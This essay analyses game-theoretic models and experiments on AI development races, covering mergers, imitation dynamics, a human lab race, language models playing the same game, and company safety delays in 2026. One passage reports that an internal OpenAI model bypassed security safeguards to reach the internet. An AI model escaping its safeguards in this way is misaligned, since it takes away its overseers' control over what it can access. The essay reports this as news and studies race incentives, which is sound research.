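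Not every model agrees. In Polborn's, having two competitors can be worse than having any other number. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competing firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

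### What this means for mergers

Competition authorities normally block mergers that would leave customers with too few suppliers, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation could make people better off in some circumstances, because the merged firm would have less reason to hurry. In their model, limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI, but it raises the risk of doom in markets below a critical size and lowers it in larger ones. Dziuda, one of the paper's co-authors, told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. A government could also start a cautious project of its own. This would add a safe competitor, and private firms might slow down in response.

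The effect of a merger also depends on which companies merge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, three teams with capabilities of 1.5, 1.3 and 0.6, enmity of 1 and full information face an 80 percent chance of disaster, because the leader is only 0.2 ahead. If the top two merge and keep the better team's capability, the lead grows to 0.9 and the chance falls to 10 percent. If the second and third merge and their combined capability reaches 1.5, there is no lead and disaster is certain. Merging the top two makes this race safest, but a competition authority would be most likely to block that merger because it removes the leader's only close rival.

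A merger can have these effects only if it keeps the number of competitors down. But investors might fund researchers who leave, and open weights let newcomers start from an existing model. Companies could also get some of the benefit without merging. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) favours joint safety tests and pooled resources, but warns that antitrust risk may deter companies from pursuing them. Such collaboration makes it easier for companies to be cautious, but they would still be rewarded for coming first.

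The strongest objection to consolidation is that it concentrates power. Vipra and Korinek consider a responsible monopolist preferable to breakneck competition, because a monopoly would give society time to understand and regulate AI. None of these models gives a reason to expect that the company that survives will be the responsible one. In a later paper, Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration in the AI market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants American antitrust agencies to prevent consolidation. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is an accident, so a sole developer that safely built an AI and used it to seize power would count as a success.

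### When developers copy whoever is doing well

Companies may not calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked for others. Developers race in pairs towards a goal that takes *W* rounds of safe work. Each round brings a small income, *b*, which the two share according to speed, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, *B*. Following safety procedures costs *c* per round. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and work *s* times as fast, but each risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. They also lose a round's income if caught.

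From time to time one developer compares its average payoff with another's. It copies the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))),

where β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. The strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents.

Suppose the goal is near enough to reach in 100 rounds of safe work, the prize is 10,000, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize and each earn 50 per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize in about 67 rounds if it avoids a setback, earning 150 per round. The table leaves out the small income from each round.

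| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent, but safe development spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, Han and colleagues see a dilemma that regulation could solve. With the same payoffs, unsafe development is a dominant strategy only up to a risk of 67 percent. Between 67 and 78 percent, it still spreads, even though a developer facing a safe rival would do better to stay safe.

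With more developers, the dilemma covers a wider range of risk levels. When five developers race, the risk has to exceed 94 percent before safe development spreads, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which will win the race. The 33 percent figure does not change.

### Reciprocity when the goal is far away

Han and colleagues also include reciprocators, which are safe in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. Reciprocators do not help when the goal is near, because an unsafe opponent gains a lead in the first round and keeps it to the end. When the goal is very far away, the prize hardly matters compared with the income from each round, and an unsafe developer profits from a reciprocator only in the first round.

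With *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5 and no monitoring, unconditional safety spreads against unsafe development only if the risk of a setback is above 64 percent. By Han and colleagues' formula, reciprocity spreads at any risk above 25 percent. That threshold is too low because the formula leaves out the risk of setbacks to reciprocators, even after they have switched to unsafe work. If they ran the same risk as their opponents, the threshold would be 50 percent, still lower than for unconditional safety.

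In this example, 50 percent is also the risk above which two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. Han and colleagues think enforcing safety can do harm when the risk is lower. If the risk is 15 percent and there is no monitoring, unsafe development spreads and each developer earns an average of 1.7 per round. If inspectors catch 60 percent of unsafe rounds, safe development spreads instead and each earns 1. Regulation does similar harm in a short race when the risk is below 33 percent, because everyone would have reached the goal sooner without regulation.

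This conclusion depends on what counts as harm. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, and no version of their model counts losses to people outside the race. They test a version in which a setback also wipes out the opponent's earnings, but their results for short races hardly change, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize. A one in three chance of losing a product may be acceptable in exchange for speed, but the same chance of a catastrophe for the public would not be, so the argument against regulation applies to ordinary commercial failures.

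### Developers with unequal influence

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places safe and unsafe developers on networks, where each races against and learns from only its neighbours. Arranging them on a grid, with four or eight neighbours each, makes almost no difference. On scale-free networks, in which a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe development becomes less common for almost every combination of speed and risk. It falls further when a developer's neighbours tend to be connected to one another.

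Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators might focus on a few influential developers and let their behaviour spread to the rest. This fits the idea that rules for the largest companies could set a standard for the industry. But their simulations have between 100 and about 1,000 developers, while only a handful of companies are at the AI frontier. With so few, each company's choice matters directly, and there may be no large group of followers to influence.

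### Imitation is not strategic choice

A company that imitates does what has been profitable so far, while a strategic company considers how its rivals will respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop at the ceiling because each knows that the others will see it stop and will then stop too. An imitator would not anticipate that response, so if it saw a rival earning more by racing, it would probably race too, even when stopping first would have ended the race.

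The 70 percent row of the table shows the difference. Imitation leads to unsafe development there because unsafe development earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. A strategic developer would stay safe if it were more than 82 percent confident that its rival would too. Inspections or a public commitment could give it that confidence, but imitators would not respond to a commitment until it had changed what others earned.

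Imitation also requires failures that developers can survive and learn from. Start-ups may well copy the release practices of successful companies, and a series of minor accidents could teach them to be careful. But if the first serious failure destroys everyone, unsafe developers will look successful until then, and nobody will have a chance to copy the cautious ones.

### Does a larger lead make the race safer?

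In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead always helps when everyone can see it. The team with the higher score is certain to win, so a team far enough behind cannot catch up however reckless it is, and the leader can be careful without losing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and in Stafford and colleagues' model, luck also plays a part, so a laggard that fears defeat may gamble on an unsafe system. The models therefore differ on how much a laggard can gain by cutting corners. A company that saves two months by skipping safety tests is a serious threat to a leader one month ahead, but very little threat to one two years ahead unless it also gets lucky.

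The number of rivals also affects what a leader achieves by slowing down. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on *k*, the value of the prize divided by what each lab keeps whoever wins. When labs are level and one slows down slightly, the others slow down only if *k* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and they speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, the other one slows down for any prize. With three, *k* must be above 3, and with five, above 15. A leader's slowdown is therefore most likely to be copied when there are two labs, and it may lead the others to speed up when there are many.

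## How people, language models and companies behave in races

Whether one developer's slowdown spreads depends on how its rivals respond, and the models described so far derive those responses from assumed payoffs. Researchers have also observed responses directly, by paying people to play a simplified AI race and by having language models play the same game. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know which kind of game the players face. Nobody knows the payoffs of real companies, which makes their conduct in 2026 harder to interpret.

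### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished the experiment. Each played one race against an anonymous partner, both acting as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race would last nine rounds. Players could see each other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

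The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could also suffer a setback and lose all their earnings, a risk that players who finished behind did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

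The payoffs below follow from the paper's formulas and show what a player could expect to earn over a whole race if both players picked one kind of development and kept to it. The last column shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock | 64% |
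| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Stag hunt | 56% |

If players had to commit in this way, racing would be dominant at 10 percent but not at 60 or 90. At 60 percent, a player should develop safely if it is more than 68 percent confident that its opponent will. At 90 percent, 3 percent confidence is enough. Yet people chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison and expected a difference.

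Players could switch between safe and unsafe play in every round, which made occasional unsafe play more tempting than the table suggests. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who was unsafe once against an opponent who was always safe would win by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and would expect about 99 points instead of 59. Always playing safe is therefore not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. When Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies, the only equilibrium at a maximum risk of 90 percent was to start safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

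They also built an evolutionary model of imitation, like Han and colleagues'. When payoffs strongly influence what players copy, the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent risk and almost none at 90. People were more careful than predicted when the risk was low and much less careful when it was high. The model fit the data best when payoffs only weakly influenced what players copied. This is a reason for caution about any model that predicts a sharp change in behaviour at a particular level of danger.

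The difference between the 10 percent group and the others is also uncertain. The experimenters added that group after seeing the first results. About two thirds of its members were South African, compared with fewer than a quarter in the 60 percent group. The difference in unsafe play is significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for players' characteristics and the links between partners' choices.

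### How players responded to each other

The clearest pattern in the experiment is that people tended to copy their opponent's last move. When two players were about level and one had just developed safely, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had chosen Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

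Some of this pattern may arise because certain pairs were more reckless than others, in which case unsafe moves by one partner would tend to accompany unsafe moves by the other even if neither was responding to the other. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for such differences between pairs, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

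The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just developed safely, each step a player trailed by raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely significant, and isn't significant if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. After a player's own unsafe round, trailing was associated with slightly lower odds of choosing Unsafe. When the analysis assumes that position has the same effect in all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. The experimenters found these patterns by exploring the data after neither of their planned hypotheses held up, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

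Participants' taste for risk doesn't explain the unsafe choices either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a large but uncertain one. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to develop unsafely.

In the experiment, one player's setback never harmed the other, which limits how far its results apply to AI. The loser of the race was also completely safe from disaster, so a trailing player could gamble on catching up, knowing that the gamble was dangerous only if it succeeded. In RAND's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a disaster also harms a player that holds back. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether fear of a shared disaster would make people slow down, or whether they would hold back to protect others.

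The players also couldn't talk to each other or make agreements. Participants could do both in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws on 43 games run between 2020 and 2024. It describes races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Agreements often emerged during play but were hard to keep.

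These games are useful mainly as a record of how informed people imagined the race before today's systems existed. Their conclusions rest on facilitators' observations, with no comparison group. Participants probably take AI risk more seriously than a typical executive or minister does. The designers also decided how dangerous AI would be in the game, so a catastrophe there is not independent evidence that racing leads to one.

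### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game: two small OpenAI models, three from Google's Gemini Flash family, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. None of these is among the strongest models at the end of 2026. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The models also responded differently to danger, as these figures for whole races show.

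| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after round 1) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 percent implies that it mostly chose Safe at 60 percent risk too. This matches the payoff table, because it raced where racing was dominant for players who committed to one policy and held back where joint safety was an equilibrium. But it was playing a copy of itself, which is much easier to rely on than a stranger because it reasons in the same way.

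The averages don't show how repetitively the models played. Pham and colleagues grouped races by the similarity of their first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People displayed all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average rate of unsafe play as people, but about half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

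The language models also differed in what best predicted their choices. A statistical model trained to predict people's next choice gave 48 percent of its weight to the opponent's last move. The figure was 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap in progress had the most weight. GPT-5-nano would therefore be a poor substitute for a person in a study of whether restraint spreads.

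Instructions affected the language models much more than anything comparable affected people. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company executive's attitude to risk, at six levels from cautious to bold. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let a language model make such decisions, whoever wrote the model's instructions might largely decide whether the company raced.

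Only the two small OpenAI models played in groups of three to five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time in groups of three, 27 percent in groups of four and 22 percent in groups of five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these results don't settle whether more developers make a race more dangerous.

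In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last, which resembles a fear of falling behind. With the boldest instructions, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63 percent) than players in last place (50 percent), probably because choosing Unsafe more often makes a player more likely to be in the lead.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules and the arithmetic. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Presenting the same game with a different story changed the model's share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. The seven models in the main comparison are mostly newer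 and may understand the game better, but the paper reports the test of rules and arithmetic only for Qwen. The seven models' choices are therefore weak evidence of what a reasoning player would do, and even weaker evidence of what companies would do.

### What companies did in late 2026

Companies face much larger stakes than players in an experiment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to access the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It added that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

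Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Companies under competitive pressure will therefore sometimes hold back a product rather than race recklessly. But withholding an unreliable model may be profitable whatever rivals do, because such a model can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. OpenAI also replaced the shelved model with a better one soon afterwards, which is closer to quality control than to pacing.

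Google kept releasing models during this period, and the last of its four Gemini 4 models came out on 18 November. In September, according to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI. The frequent releases show that Google was not waiting for its competitors before selling new models, but they do not prove that it sped up its research, since it must have done much of the work on these models earlier.

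Of these cases, Anthropic's training delay is the closest to pacing, and no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January and said it would wait longer if safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in such a close race, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

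Delaying training by six weeks may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the six weeks, so it can still find improvements to use when training starts.

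Lifland expects more from Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
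| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers apply the rule throughout the time when AI is rapidly improving itself, but Anthropic has adopted its rule only as an experiment. Waiting has a limited effect because researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day wait would provide much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Both analyses use the same underlying model, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation.

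However, what a company gives up is better evidence of its motives than how much the world benefits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders saw neither the original training date nor the decision to move it. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The article accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

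Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reported, but index funds also had to buy them at the close, so the cause of the rise is uncertain. If a reputation for caution attracts investors and customers, a small delay could pay for itself even when rivals race. The delay affected one stage of a process that had been getting faster. METR estimated, according to WPXI, that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

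Anthropic may have given up more by an earlier decision to hold back Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice part of an advantage, though the estimate is its own and the company delayed a release, not research.

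### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also written down how they might respond to competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed something similar. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of some protections depended on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

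These clauses have a reasonable justification, since one company's safeguards prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI requires itself to confirm the change first, which offers some protection against relaxing rules because of a rumour.

The clauses concern what a company would do if a rival were careless, so they provide some evidence about P and S in the two-by-two game. They provide much less evidence about T and R, which determine whether racing is dominant, because a company could keep the right to match a reckless rival whether or not it would take advantage of a careful one.

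A pledge that Anthropic made in June 2026 is more relevant. As Tech Trenches describes it, the company would slow down only if every rival did the same. This is the policy of a player in a stag hunt, but Tech Trenches dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival would always refuse. The November delay had no such condition. But a company might take a small step alone because it loses little by doing so, or to encourage others to follow, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic would make a larger slowdown alone.

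Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, depends on what rivals do. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply even if every rival stopped. Thezvi has asked him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he would, his objection is mainly about trust. If not, he prefers everyone continuing to everyone pausing, as players do in the game called deadlock, though he might still want everyone to go more slowly.

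### What would count as evidence

A race can continue in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. A company's behavior after its rivals have slowed down, when it has good evidence that they have, is more useful for telling the two apart.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. While everyone is racing, a company with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would certainly race, and one with stag-hunt payoffs would race 90 percent of the time because it distrusts the others. Seeing the company race therefore lowers the probability of a stag hunt only from 50 to 47 percent. Now suppose its rivals verifiably slow down, and that a stag-hunt company would follow 80 percent of the time and a prisoner's-dilemma company 20 percent. If the company follows, the probability of a stag hunt rises from 50 to 80 percent,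 and if it keeps racing, the probability falls to 20 percent.

In every round of the laboratory experiment, players could see a safe move and respond to it. No comparable case exists yet among the leading AI companies. Google released its last two Gemini 4 models after Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay, but they were presumably well under way by then. OpenAI published its essay calling for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's announcement, too soon to be a response to the new measures. OpenAI's pause in September came after an incident of its own.

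If Chinese AI progress slowed after an American slowdown, that alone would not show that Chinese developers had chosen to cooperate. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American work. An American slowdown might therefore slow Chinese progress by itself. To tell whether Chinese developers were cooperating, an observer would need to know whether they had reduced their own efforts, for example by using less computing power for research.

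A company might also match a slowdown only because it fears that its rivals will resume racing if it does not, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Such a company would still be tempted to cheat in secret. To learn whether it would, an observer would need to know how it acts when it believes that its rivals have slowed down and cannot see its work.

A company that kept racing after a rival announced a slowdown might not believe the rival. Evaluators inside the slowing company could reduce that doubt by confirming when training started and what research continued in the meantime. OpenAI has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time. This could show competitors roughly how fast it is moving, though not everything it is working on. If Anthropic's evaluators confirmed a longer delay and competitors with similar models then sped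 up, that would be much stronger evidence that racing is the dominant strategy than anything the companies did in 2026.
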